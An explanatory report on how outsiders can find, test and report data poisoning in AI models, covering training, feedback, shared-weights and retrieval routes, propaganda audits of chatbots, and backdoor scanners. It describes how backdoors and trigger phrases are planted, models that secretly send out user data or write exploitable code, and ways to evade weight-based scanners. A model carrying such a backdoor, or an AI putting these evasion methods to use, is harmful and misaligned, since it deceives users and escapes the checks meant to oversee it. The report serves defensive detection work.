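# How outsiders can find and report data poisoning in AI models

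## How poisoned data reaches a model and who might notice

Data poisoning means deliberately planting or altering data that an AI model learns from in order to change the model's behaviour. Most of the current concern is about large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. A developer makes such a model by running a vast amount of text through it and adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the model predicts that text well. The weights store everything the model has learned, so anyone who gets text into the training data has some influence over the finished model, even with no contact with the company that built it.

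Some poisoned data affects every answer a model gives on a subject, for instance by making it always describe one company in negative terms. A backdoor is harder to spot because it is behaviour trained into the model that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase. Without the trigger the model behaves normally, so ordinary tests can miss the problem.

Retrieval poisoning is closely related to training-data poisoning, but it changes a model's answers without changing the model. Many chatbots search the web or a store of documents while they answer, and somebody can plant a page there for the model to find.

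### The routes in

*A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) sorts published attacks by target: pretraining, fine-tuning, human feedback, retrieval, and models that handle more than text. It also records whether the attacker trained the poisoned model or only supplied the data, a distinction that matters for another route, shared model files.

A page written in bad faith and posted on an ordinary blog may enter a model through pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Automated crawlers copy public pages in bulk, including personal websites and blog posts, according to Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The page's author controls what it contains, but whoever runs the crawl decides whether to collect it, and the model's developer decides whether to filter it out. Research on expired web domains and Wikipedia snapshots suggests that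 attackers could use this route in practice. Any effect is stored in the model's weights, so deleting the page later does not change a model already trained on it.

The same text could also arrive during fine-tuning, when a developer changes the model's weights again by training it on a smaller set of examples, often questions paired with good answers. It would enter through whoever assembles the set, who may be the developer, a contractor, or the maintainer of a public dataset that others download. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) note in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that an attacker could infiltrate the outside contractors who supply such data, but that researchers have studied the feasibility of this much less than that of planting web pages.

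An attacker can also poison a model through user feedback, without planting a document. Developers ask people to rate a model's answers and then train the model towards the answers those people preferred, so a dishonest rater can push it in a chosen direction. Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr built a backdoor by poisoning this preference data. The company controls this route because it chooses the raters and decides whether to use ordinary users' ratings. The effect is again in the model's weights.

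Shared model files are another route. Some developers publish their models' weights ("open-weight" models), and anyone can download a copy, retrain it and upload the altered version under a new name. The uploader controls the contents of that version. The hosting site, most often Hugging Face, can take the file down but can't delete copies already downloaded. In *Trained to betray*, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn that poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model) can let an attacker run commands on someone else's computer.

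Two other problems can arrive by the same route and are easy to confuse with data poisoning. One is direct tampering with the weights. TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* describes a November 2026 demonstration in which Microsoft researchers created a backdoor by changing a handful of a model's neurons. The other is malware packaged with a model. In the same month, the security company JFrog caught an account publishing fake models that stole passwords and keys. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories the same day, but that the site had given no warning about one of the fakes even though it contained no weights. Someone reading the files can find this kind of malware because it is code, but a learned backdoor adds no code to find.

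Poisoning through retrieval differs from the other routes because it leaves the model's weights unchanged. The site owner controls the page, but whether the model reads it depends on the search index and the company running the chatbot. A planted page can take effect as soon as the system finds it, and it can affect several companies' models at once. It stops working once the page is gone and any stored copies have expired. Fixing the problem therefore means removing or blocking the source, whereas poisoned weights may need further training or replacement.

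### Why a few hundred documents can matter

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, and one earlier experiment used 0.1%. Under that assumption, larger models would be harder to poison, because they train on more text and the attacker would have to supply more poisoned text. The largest model Souly and colleagues trained used 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Poisoning 0.1% of that data would have taken roughly 155,000 documents of the length they used.

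Their study, a collaboration between the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute published in October 2025, tested the assumption. The researchers trained models from scratch at four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (roughly, weights). Each model got about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard ratio for efficient training. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into that text. For the two smaller sizes, they also tried half and double the amount of clean text. They trained three models for each of the 24 combinations, 72 in total.

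The poisoned documents paired a trigger phrase with random text to teach a model to produce gibberish after the trigger. The researchers had each model continue 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the output. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is, token by token, so gibberish scores high. Text was already visibly damaged when perplexity rose by 50.

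The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200. Training on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest model did not protect the largest. In Anthropic's charts, the effect of 250 documents is weakest on the smallest model. Those documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest's. Bigger models may learn more from each example, which would make up for the dilution.

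A model that produces gibberish is not very worrying on its own. The researchers chose that behaviour because they could measure it during pretraining, while a backdoor that writes unsafe code only becomes measurable after more training. They didn't test whether the backdoor survives post-training, the later rounds of fine-tuning and feedback that turn a raw model into an assistant, and they state that they didn't demonstrate an end-to-end attack. Earlier findings on survival are inconclusive. In a side experiment, continued training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched a model's output from English to German. Anthropic says the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour. It also argues that attackers struggle less with the number of documents than with getting any particular document into the training set.

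In the fine-tuning half of the study, Souly and colleagues trained Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger was present. Whether the backdoor worked again depended on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made very little difference. They got the same result with GPT-3.5 Turbo, using the fine-tuning service that OpenAI offers to customers. Without the trigger, the model's refusals and general abilities looked normal.

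Later demonstrations, mostly with open-weight models, have produced more harmful behaviour. The best known is by Katie Paxton-Fear, whom TechNews' *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026) describes as a security lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University and an advocate for Semgrep, a company that sells code-scanning tools. Priyadarshini (2026), in *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI*, reported that in July 2026 she poisoned an open-weight model in about an hour for less than $100. According to Antipov (2026), in *Доверяете коду от искусственного интеллекта?*, Paxton-Fear first taught the model a new coding style, which it kept using even after a direct instruction to stop. She then used ten training examples to make it write code with a security hole that could let an attacker run commands remotely. The model kept producing the hole in response to new requests and in subject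 areas that the examples hadn't covered. She found that larger models were easier to alter than small ones.

Antipov also describes a model that David Kaplan of the security company Origin had built earlier, which secretly sent the user's data out through an email tool during drug-development work. In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, Mada put a backdoor into five open-weight models of different designs. Each model still behaved normally outside the chosen setting.

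These tests answer the objection about gibberish, but only for an attacker who already controls the training examples or the model file. The pretraining experiments cover the more alarming attacker, a stranger with a website, but the harm they demonstrated is mild. None of this work shows a stranger's web pages putting dangerous code into a finished commercial assistant. Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (July 2026) acknowledged that there was no public evidence of anyone deliberately poisoning a widely used open model. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because such poisoning would be hard to detect.

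### What outsiders can see

In this report, an outsider is anyone who reports a problem with a company's model and is not an employee or contractor of that company. Outsiders can question the model, study its outputs and read the public web, including pages the model cites. They can also examine any datasets or weights the developer has released. Only the company knows what went into a private training mix, what its filters removed and what its logs contain.

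| Route | What an outsider can examine | What the company or host holds |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining crawl | Public pages, open datasets, the model's outputs | The final training mix and the filter records |
| Fine-tuning set | Open datasets, the model's outputs | Private examples and the identity of their writers |
| User feedback | The model's outputs | The ratings, the accounts behind them and their use in training |
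| Shared model file | The weights, the accompanying files, the uploader's public page | The host's account and download records |
| Retrieved page | The page itself and often a citation to it | Search logs and stored copies |

Outsiders have the best chance of tracing poisoned data when a model retrieves it, because the suspicious answer may link to the suspicious page. When the data enters through pretraining, an outsider may find a strange output and a matching web page but have no way of knowing whether the page was in the training data.

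Open weights should help outsiders find poisoning, but sources disagree about how much. Semgrep argues that they help very little. An engineer can take apart an ordinary program and work out what it does, but nobody can yet do this with a model. Logs don't solve the problem, because they record prompts and responses, not changes to the weights. flyingpenguin's *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights* argues that having the weights is what makes an audit possible. Its main example is a set of detectors that Anthropic built to read a model's internal activity. They separated bad behaviour from normal behaviour with a score above 99%, where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect. However, Anthropic had planted the backdoors being tested, so the result is weaker evidence that the detectors would catch a backdoor whose existence and purpose are unknown. Microsoft (2026) has published research towards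 a scanner for open-weight models, which suggests that detection is difficult but may be possible.

flyingpenguin is on firmer ground about altered copies. A retrained model is a new file with a new digital fingerprint, so anyone who checks the fingerprint against the original release can tell them apart. (A match proves only that the copy is faithful. The original could itself contain poison.) Users who reach a model over the internet can't run even this check, and the provider can swap the model behind the service without telling them. An outsider who saw something odd on Monday may be testing a different model on Friday.

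Anthropic argues that poisoning somewhat favours the defender, because the attacker has to commit first and the defender can then inspect both the data and the trained model. If the model is closed, however, only the company can inspect them. An outsider may well be the one who notices something wrong, and needs a way to report the suspicion.

### The terms for reporting

The existing ways to report poisoned data come mostly from software security. AI reports describe flaws, which are any conditions or behaviours of a system that break a safety, security or similar policy, whether or not they have caused harm. A vulnerability disclosure programme is a published way to report security flaws, with rules but no payment. A bug bounty is a disclosure programme that pays for valid reports. A coordinator, such as the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) in the United States, passes a report to all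 the parties it affects. Triage means sorting incoming reports by validity, severity and owner. For poisoning, the owner may be a model developer, a dataset maintainer, a hosting site or the operator of a search index.

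## Finding suspected poisoning from outside

Outsiders can look for poisoning in a chatbot's answers, in the public pages that models draw on, in open training datasets, and in the weights of open models. Anyone with a browser can question a chatbot, while scanning weights takes some programming and a computer that can run the model. None of these searches works well against a hidden trigger in a closed model.

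### Auditing chatbot answers

An audit starts with a list of false claims that a suspected campaign has spread. The auditor turns each claim into a question, puts it to several chatbots, and records whether each answer repeats the claim, rebuts it or avoids it. A chatbot may answer the same question differently each time, so the auditor has to ask it several times in fresh sessions. The auditor also has to record citations separately, because a chatbot may link to a propaganda site while explaining that the site is wrong.

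An audit requires little money, and most of the time it takes goes on labelling the answers. Its main limitation is that it only covers claims the auditor already knows about. The choice of questions can also change the result enormously, which is the main lesson of a long dispute over Russian propaganda.

### The Pravda network

Pravda (Russian for "truth") is a Moscow-based network of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that about 40 of the sites are in Russian and have domain names that refer to regions of Ukraine. In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, warned that the network seemed to be aimed more at chatbots than at people. The project called this tactic "LLM grooming".

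NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, had already found a similar problem with a different Russian network. *Top 10 generative AI models mimic Russian disinformation claims* (Sadeghi, 2024) reported that leading chatbots repeated stories from a set of fake local news sites in a third of their answers. John Mark Dougan, a former Florida deputy sheriff who fled to Moscow, created those sites. He has told a conference of Russian officials that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI".

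NewsGuard's audit of Pravda followed in March 2025. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) reported in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time, and that the network had published 3.6 million articles in 2024. According to the news site The Decoder, the audit used 15 false stories that Pravda sites had spread between April 2022 and February 2025.

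*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025, Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review) reported a very different result. On 22 April 2025, the researchers put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok. Five questions came from NewsGuard's report, three covered widely debunked claims, and five closely followed very specific claims on Pravda sites. They asked each chatbot every question four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim. Pravda links appeared in 34 of the 416 (8%), and only four of those 34 answers used the link to support the claim.

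These rates varied widely by chatbot and type of question. Copilot produced 28 of the 34 answers with Pravda links, so it cited the network in more than a quarter of its answers. ChatGPT and Gemini never cited it. None of the 96 answers to broad questions had a Pravda link, compared with 14 of 160 answers to NewsGuard's questions and 20 of 160 answers to the very specific ones.

Alyukov and colleagues blame data voids, which are topics on which reliable sources have published little. When a chatbot with web search gets an obscure question, the only relevant source it finds may be a Pravda page. They argue that successful grooming would affect answers to all kinds of questions. They also argue that a network trying to exploit voids would concentrate on obscure topics, whereas Pravda translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk regardless of what other outlets cover. They criticise NewsGuard for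 withholding its full list of questions and its labelling rules, and for using obscure questions designed to get past safety filters. They also say it did not distinguish answers that repeated a claim from those that flagged it as disinformation.

These are good reasons not to treat 33% as the rate an ordinary user would see. The argument against deliberate manipulation is weaker, because somebody can fill a data void on purpose. *Talking points*, Maristany de las Casas's (2025) investigation for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, describes grooming as an attempt to target data voids. Alyukov and colleagues accept that they can't entirely rule out deliberate manipulation, and their sample was small and only in English.

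Neither audit shows that Pravda changed any model's weights. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* says that the network's content enters chatbots' training data, but a wrong answer that links to a Pravda page is stronger evidence of retrieval than of training.

Later audits have not settled the matter. In November 2025 the University of Technology Sydney published an informal retest in which ChatGPT and Copilot dismissed two of the claims NewsGuard had tested as false and linked to fact-checks (UTS, 2025). In July 2026 the British think tank Demos published an analysis of 3,000 answers from five models about claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, an EU-sanctioned propaganda outfit founded by the late Yevgeny Prigozhin. According to InternetUA's *Дослідження: ШІ відтворює російські фейки* (2026), about one in six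 answers supported or amplified the claims, another 31% used them without naming their source, and 52% rebutted them.

The highest figures come from the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), which deliberately chose topics with little or no mainstream coverage. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) found contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of answers from both Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large. However, Greene and Shapiro's *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (December 2026) announced a much larger, automated study in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences. The study found that leading chatbots repeat and cite Kremlin propaganda much less than earlier work suggested, especially when answering general questions about Ukraine. When the chatbots did give the Kremlin's view, they questioned it more than half the time.

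| Published | Auditor | Questions about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Sadeghi | Stories from fake local news sites | A third of answers repeated them |
| March 2025 | Sadeghi and Blachez | 15 false stories spread by Pravda | 33% repeated them |
| October 2025 | Alyukov and colleagues | 13 claims, from famous to very obscure | 5% supported them, 8% cited Pravda |
| July 2026 | Demos, via InternetUA | Claims from one sanctioned group | About 17% supported them |
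| October 2026 | GDI | Topics with little reliable coverage | 70% and 71% repeated contested or false claims |
| December 2026 | Greene and Shapiro | Kremlin narratives and Ukraine in general | Much less than earlier audits |

The auditors tested different models on different claims, so the rows don't form a trend. But they fit a pattern in which chatbots do fairly well on well-covered subjects and badly on subjects where almost all the available material comes from a propagandist. An outsider's audit is therefore more informative if it includes both ordinary and obscure questions and reports the results for each separately.

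Mistral and OpenAI gave Demos general replies. Mistral said that it took disinformation extremely seriously and kept improving its methods for detecting it. OpenAI said that ChatGPT draws on a wide range of public sources and cites them openly, and that the company filters harmful content and works on detecting covert influence campaigns. As InternetUA reported the replies, neither company mentioned blocking a particular site or correcting a particular answer. GDI, by contrast, suggests keeping a regularly updated list of sites linked to hostile states and having chatbots exclude those sites.

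### Watching the sources

Outsiders can also watch the pages that chatbots read, which can reveal a planted text before it has affected many answers. The web is too big to watch in full, but research on Reddit comments suggests that a short list of pages may be enough for a given topic.

*Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) studied AI systems that run many web searches and write a report with citations. The Cornell Tech researchers gave three open-source systems 176 questions on 11 topics, such as cancelling a subscription or choosing antivirus software. Pages the public can write on, mostly Reddit threads, made up 17–23% of the pages retrieved. The systems repeatedly retrieved the same few of these pages. One system, OmniThink, retrieved the same YouTube page for 11 questions about products.

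The researchers then simulated an attack on the page that came up most often for each topic. Their software intercepted the search results on the way to the AI system and added about 13 words promoting something that didn't exist, so they posted nothing online. In one example, they added a sentence praising a fictitious restaurant, Sol Azteca, to the text of a Reddit thread about food in Austin, and the finished report recommended it.

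Across the three systems, the altered page turned up in 57–76% of runs. When it did, the report named the invented product or business 38–51% of the time, or in 22–37% of all runs. The attack still worked when the systems read whole Reddit threads and the planted text was at most 4% of what they retrieved. It was less effective on some topics, because searches about weight-loss supplements returned almost no recurring public pages and the systems tended not to recommend an unknown cryptocurrency.

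Zhang and colleagues couldn't test commercial products without putting false text on the live web, so they instead counted how often the products cited pages that anyone can write to. Such pages made up 12% of the citations in Google's Gemini Deep Research but only three of the 748 in OpenAI's equivalent. The danger may therefore vary widely between products.

A defender can start as the attacker does, by asking many versions of a question and noting which editable pages keep appearing, and then check those pages for new text. For questions about cancelling a Comcast subscription, the three systems had 8, 20 and 48 recurring pages, few enough for a small group to read. People who know the subject have to do the checking, because simple filters fail. Zhang and colleagues found that the planted sentences were slightly more fluent than genuine comments, so a filter for odd-looking text would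 tend to remove the genuine ones. Comparing whole reports didn't help either, because poisoned reports looked very similar to clean ones.

After an early version of the paper came out, moderators of a Reddit community about medical supplements said that spammers were targeting the community, and they changed its rules. Zhang and colleagues then simulated an attack using 460 questions about supplements, and 10% of the reports recommended a compound that doesn't exist. *Как обмануть ChatGPT короткой фразой c Reddit?* (Antipov, 2026) quotes Reddit's response that it has long fought spam and coordinated fake activity, and that it may ask the owner of a suspicious account to prove that a human runs it.

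Wikipedia is easier to watch because it keeps a public history of every edit. Ridl, a site that covers Russian politics, reports that the French agency Viginum documented Pravda links being systematically inserted into Wikipedia articles. Anyone can search for links to another suspect domain in the same way. Plausible text with respectable-looking references is harder to catch. Zhang and colleagues describe one editor whose hundreds of fake articles about Russian history went unnoticed on Chinese Wikipedia for over a decade.

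Code repositories also record who changed what and when, so a volunteer can follow changes to a popular project or dataset. But it takes a programmer to spot an unsafe code example, and an attacker can publish new repositories that have no regular readers.

Operators of fake site networks can reveal themselves by publishing unusually fast. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* describes a supposed American think tank whose website published about a hundred reports in nine days, totalling more than half a million words. Seventy-three appeared within two days, and none had a named author. Nick Cleveland-Stout, a researcher at the Quincy Institute in Washington, wrote about the operation and found that an advertising firm had built the site and had received nearly a million dollars from the Israeli government through subcontracts. Identifying who was behind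 the site required investigating contracts, but not access to any AI company's systems.

### Campaigns that announce themselves

Some poisoners work in public. Reddit's r/poison community began in January 2026 and had 46,000 followers by August, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). In June, its members posted the false claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies after the vice president bit him. For a while, people who asked DuckDuckGo about it got an AI search summary stating that Trump had died of rabies on 7 June. The error was apparently gone by the time AdNews reported it.

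The group belongs to a wider protest movement that, according to TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini*, aims to feed future models enough bad material to make them less useful. A Reddit spokesperson, who called the group "r/poisonai", told AdNews that Reddit had taken no action against it because the posts were clearly satire and so not generally misleading under Reddit's rules.

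The posts in a campaign like this give outsiders the exact false claim, the date and the page, so a volunteer can start questioning chatbots the same day. Sillier claims are easier to trace to the campaign because no honest source would have made them independently. The rabies story shows that a search summary can repeat a joke, but not that r/poison has damaged any model's training. Unlike this campaign, someone planting a believable lie for money has no reason to announce it.

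### Searching open datasets

If a developer has published its training data, outsiders can search the data directly. Infini-gram, a tool that Jiacheng Liu and colleagues released in 2024, can count in a fraction of a second how often an exact phrase occurs in trillions of tokens of text. OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, finds long passages in a model's answer that also occur word for word in the training data, and displays the documents that contain them. It works for the institute's own OLMo models, whose training data is public.

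A typical search starts with a suspicious phrase or web domain and returns a list of matching documents and their addresses. Both tools are free, and most of the work is reading the matches. If a model's training data is unpublished, an outsider can still consult Common Crawl, a non-profit web archive that many developers use. Its public index shows whether the archive copied pages from a suspect site, but not whether a developer kept those pages.

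The best-known case of outsiders getting an open dataset repaired involved illegal images, not poisoning. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B, a public list of billions of captioned web images, contained links to more than a thousand confirmed images of child sexual abuse. LAION, the German non-profit behind the list, withdrew it and released a cleaned version in August 2024. The Stanford team could check the images against databases of known abuse material. Nobody has a comparable database of poisoned text, so a volunteer looking for poisoning first needs a clue about where to look.

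Exact search also misses paraphrases, and a match doesn't prove that the document caused the model's answer. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, 250 documents were enough to poison a model. That many would be a tiny fraction of a dataset this size, and someone who didn't know the trigger would have little to search for.

### Why questions rarely find a hidden trigger

The same problem defeats anyone who tries to find a backdoor by questioning the model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a small model that learned to agree with a user's mistakes whenever the prompt began with "Quartz ledger:". That phrase is four tokens long, and the model's vocabulary of 49,152 tokens allows nearly six quintillion four-token sequences. Trying them all at a million guesses a second would take about 185,000 years. The tester would also have to recognise the bad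 behaviour when it appeared, which is hard if the backdoor only makes some code slightly less safe.

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) found in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that part of a trigger is often enough to set off a backdoor, which makes searching for triggers a little easier. In the smallest model they tested, with 270 million parameters, a single token from the trigger worked about half the time. An outsider could feasibly try every token in turn on a model like that. However, other models needed more of the phrase, and an outsider can't count on an attacker choosing a trigger that is so easy to set off.

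A trigger can also be a topic or a situation. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work out triggers of this kind, such as the year being 2028, from a model's internal activity. They made the task easier by assuming that the tester already knew what the bad behaviour was. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Scanning open-weight models

For open models, scanners avoid much of the guessing. The one by Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, exploits the fact that models memorise some of their training data and that backdoored models memorise the poisoned examples especially well. It works in stages:

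1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally opens a user's turn and lets it continue. It does this with 510 different settings for how the model chooses words. Some of the resulting text closely resembles the training examples, including the trigger.
2. It groups similar outputs and extracts the strings that keep recurring.
3. It puts pieces of those strings in front of ordinary prompts and measures how the model reacts. A real trigger tends to make the output more predictable and very different from the usual answer. The model also processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt, which shows up in its attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token influences the others.
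4. It ranks the candidates, so that a person can try the most suspicious ones.

The scanner needs no further training of the model and no prior knowledge of what the backdoor does. Khilar reports that it detected 36 of 41 backdoored models (88%) with no false alarms. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) says the test included 13 clean models. The result is encouraging, but the sample is small. A scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13.

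Microsoft says the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response. Backdoors with varied output, such as unsafe code, are harder to reconstruct. Topic-based triggers may be harder still. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test on a model with a backdoor tied to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts the model produced without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor. The test covered only the idea behind the scanner's first stage, but the later stages can't work on a trigger that never leaks.

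Khilar, an independent researcher, found a way to look for triggers without running the suspect model. The method subtracts the weights of the original model from those of the retrained copy and measures how strongly the difference affects each token in the vocabulary. These scores are nearly useless on their own because all retrained copies of a model change in similar ways, so Khilar compares them with the scores of about five clean copies and picks the token that stands out most. For the "Quartz ledger:" model, the method returned "ledger".

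The method found part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors in the main test. It wrongly flagged two of six clean models, but a version that corrects for differences in training flagged none. Khilar also found ways to evade the method. One attack kept the backdoor training out of the scanned layers and some beyond them, then filled those layers with unrelated changes. The method missed the trigger in all 16 models made this way. In eight of them, the unrelated changes were random noise, and the backdoor still worked perfectly. Another attack trained the model to keep the suspicious score low, also without weakening the backdoor. The tests used small models and an artificial task, so they provide little evidence about models with many billions of parameters.

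Other scanners have had more trouble with clean models. In an early trial with three backdoored models and five clean ones, the scanner in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) labelled clean models "suspicious" because it found oddities it couldn't connect to any harmful action. During development, a harmless tutorial on a common way of encoding text caused a false alarm.

Even a low false-alarm rate is a problem when real backdoors are rare, and *Compositional Threat Analysis* found no publicly confirmed backdoor in a released model. If a volunteer scans 1,000 clean models with a tool that has a 2% false-alarm rate, it will wrongly flag about 20 of them. A report that names a trigger is much more useful than a bare warning, because someone else can type the trigger in and see what happens.

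Some poisoning uses no trigger. For example, a coding model may have learned to write a certain security hole whenever the task calls for that kind of code. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) points out that searching for a trigger makes no sense in this case. It also describes BAIT, a scanner that looks for the attacker's intended output instead. BAIT tries many possible first words for a response, adding each one to the same set of ordinary prompts. If the model writes the same continuation for every prompt, that continuation may be the planted response. BAIT requires access to the model's word probabilities, and it is much better suited to finding a fixed response than a security hole that takes a different form in each program.

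### What volunteers can still find

Volunteers are mostly limited to finding poisoning that has a visible effect or source. They can notice that a chatbot always favours one company, trace a strange claim to the page the chatbot cites, or spot a burst of new sites with no named authors. Knowledge of a subject or language helps with this work, and an AI company's security team may lack it. The work also splits easily into small tasks, such as one person watching ten pages, which makes the effort easier to keep up.

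Volunteers can also help find hidden triggers by recording odd phrases that recur next to similar text on many unrelated sites. An attacker who wants to plant a backdoor through web pages has to publish the trigger, probably hundreds of times, so these phrases are worth recording even before anyone knows whether a model has learned them. An attacker can make the trigger harder to find by using a common phrase or by showing the pages only to crawlers.

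The other way to find poisoning is by luck. When a very large number of people use a chatbot, one of them may type a trigger by accident and get a bizarre answer. A tester could not have guessed that exact input, so it is worth saving in full, including stray symbols and pasted text, along with the date and the name of the model.

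## Testing whether it is poisoning

A strange answer can have several causes besides poisoning. The model may have invented a fact, or repeated an honest mistake from a page it read. It may have relied on the only page it could find about an obscure subject. A page may have contained hidden instructions for the model, or the user's question may have contained a false assumption.

The tester starts with the easiest tests, which are repeating the question in fresh sessions, rewording it and asking control questions. The tester then turns web search off, tries other versions of the model and other companies' models, and looks for the planted text and its date. Honest mistakes are the hardest cause to rule out, because a model repeats them just as it repeats planted lies.

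### Asking again

Earlier messages and saved memories can influence an answer, and some "Summarize with AI" links carry hidden prompts that favour a particular company. The tester should therefore open a new conversation for every run and turn memory off.

If a suspicious answer doesn't reappear in a single rerun, that doesn't rule out poisoning. In *What Drives AI Citations?*, Chen and Koudas (2026) asked a small ChatGPT model 651 shopping questions about US home internet several times. The model writes its own search queries, and two runs on the same day shared only 2.7% of the queries and 15% of the cited pages. Some chatbots vary more than others. When Alyukov and colleagues repeated their questions about Russian propaganda, Gemini's answers differed on whether they supported the false claim 17% of the time, compared with 3–4% for the other three chatbots.

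Repeating the prompt also helps to expose invented facts, which often change from run to run, while a claim taken from a page tends to keep the same details. A citation does not rule out invention. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) mentions a study of the AI summaries above Google's search results that found the cited sources did not support about one claim in nine. Most of those claims just lacked a citation, but a few were fabricated. The tester has to open the cited page and check that it makes the claim.

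To deal with leading questions, NPR and NewsGuard asked about each false story both neutrally ("did this happen?") and as if it were true ("why did this happen?"). A claim that appears only after the second kind of question may come from the user.

Repeating a suspect page's wording in a question may affect the answer more than the question's tone does. In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) made up 56 false stories that the web had nothing about, published one page for each, and questioned three chatbots. The planted page turned up in 31% of the 504 answers. Excited or sceptical wording made no significant difference, but adding two phrases from the page to a neutral question raised the rate from 31% to 39%. A tester should therefore keep the suspect page's odd phrases out of the question. The tester should also ask every question in the same language,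 since NPR cites research in which models were more positive about China's government when asked in Chinese.

The tester should decide what counts as a hit before starting. NPR checked whether each answer began correctly, analysed the claim accurately at some point and reached the right conclusion. An answer that met all three criteria counted as a debunking, one that met none as a complete failure and anything else as muddled. The muddled category is useful for answers like Meta AI's, which repeated a false story about Ukrainian soldiers and expressed doubt only in the sixth paragraph. The tester shouldn't count the odd answer that prompted the investigation as one of the runs, because it was the reason for choosing the question.

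### Control questions

Control questions show how often the model gets similar things wrong when nobody has interfered. One kind is a broad question on the same subject that reliable sources cover well. The more useful kind asks about a false claim that is as obscure as the suspect one but that nobody has published. If the model confirms the two claims equally often, it is probably inventing answers about things it knows little about.

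The tester has to check that the control claims are absent from the web. Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) made this kind of check in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* before they published articles about made-up subjects and monitored ten AI search services for them. They searched the web, questioned the services, and had two people judge whether any answer already contained the material. An outsider testing somebody else's page can adapt this check by searching for each control claim first and never posting it.

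Several control claims are better than one, because a single control could be unusually easy or hard and give a misleading result. In Guerra and colleagues' experiment, differences between individual stories accounted for about 37% of the variation that the other factors didn't explain.

Controls can't show that a lack of reliable sources is the innocent explanation because, as in the Pravda dispute, someone may have filled the gap on purpose. Guerra and colleagues deliberately filled such a gap.

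### Turning off search and switching models

A claim that disappears when web search is off probably came from a page the model looked up, while one that persists is probably in the model's weights. Not every chatbot app lets users turn search off, but a tester can often do so through the company's API, the interface that programmers use. However, the API can behave differently from the app. Guerra and colleagues found that the APIs for Gemini and Perplexity matched the consumer versions, but ChatGPT's didn't.

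A missing citation can't replace this test. In Chen and Koudas's study, every page that ChatGPT cited had come up in its own searches. But in 46% of the cases where it named a brand that the question hadn't mentioned, none of the cited pages named that brand, so the brand apparently came from the model's training. Training also affects what the model searches for. ChatGPT included a brand in its search queries 67% of the time if it already associated the brand with the question, and 11% of the time otherwise. A claim can therefore depend on both training and retrieval.

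The tester should count refusals separately, because a model that refuses to answer with search turned off may still have poisoned weights. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reported that chatbots were spreading false claims twice as often as the year before, after companies had both given them web access and made them refuse less often.

Older versions of a model can help show when a claim entered its weights. A model can't have learned a claim from a page published after its training data was collected. If an older version doesn't repeat the claim with search turned off and a newer one does, the claim probably entered between the two versions. Testers can compare a shared model file with the original release. If only the altered copy shows the problem, the uploader's retraining probably caused it.

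Other companies' models give a weaker clue. If several repeat the claim with search on, they have probably found the same page. If only one does, the cause may be its training data or its search engine. Liu and colleagues compared the 20 sites that each of ten services cited most. For an average pair of services, only about a fifth of the sites on the two lists combined appeared on both. Baidu's Wenxin cited the publishing site Baijiahao more than any other source, and none of the other nine cited it at all.

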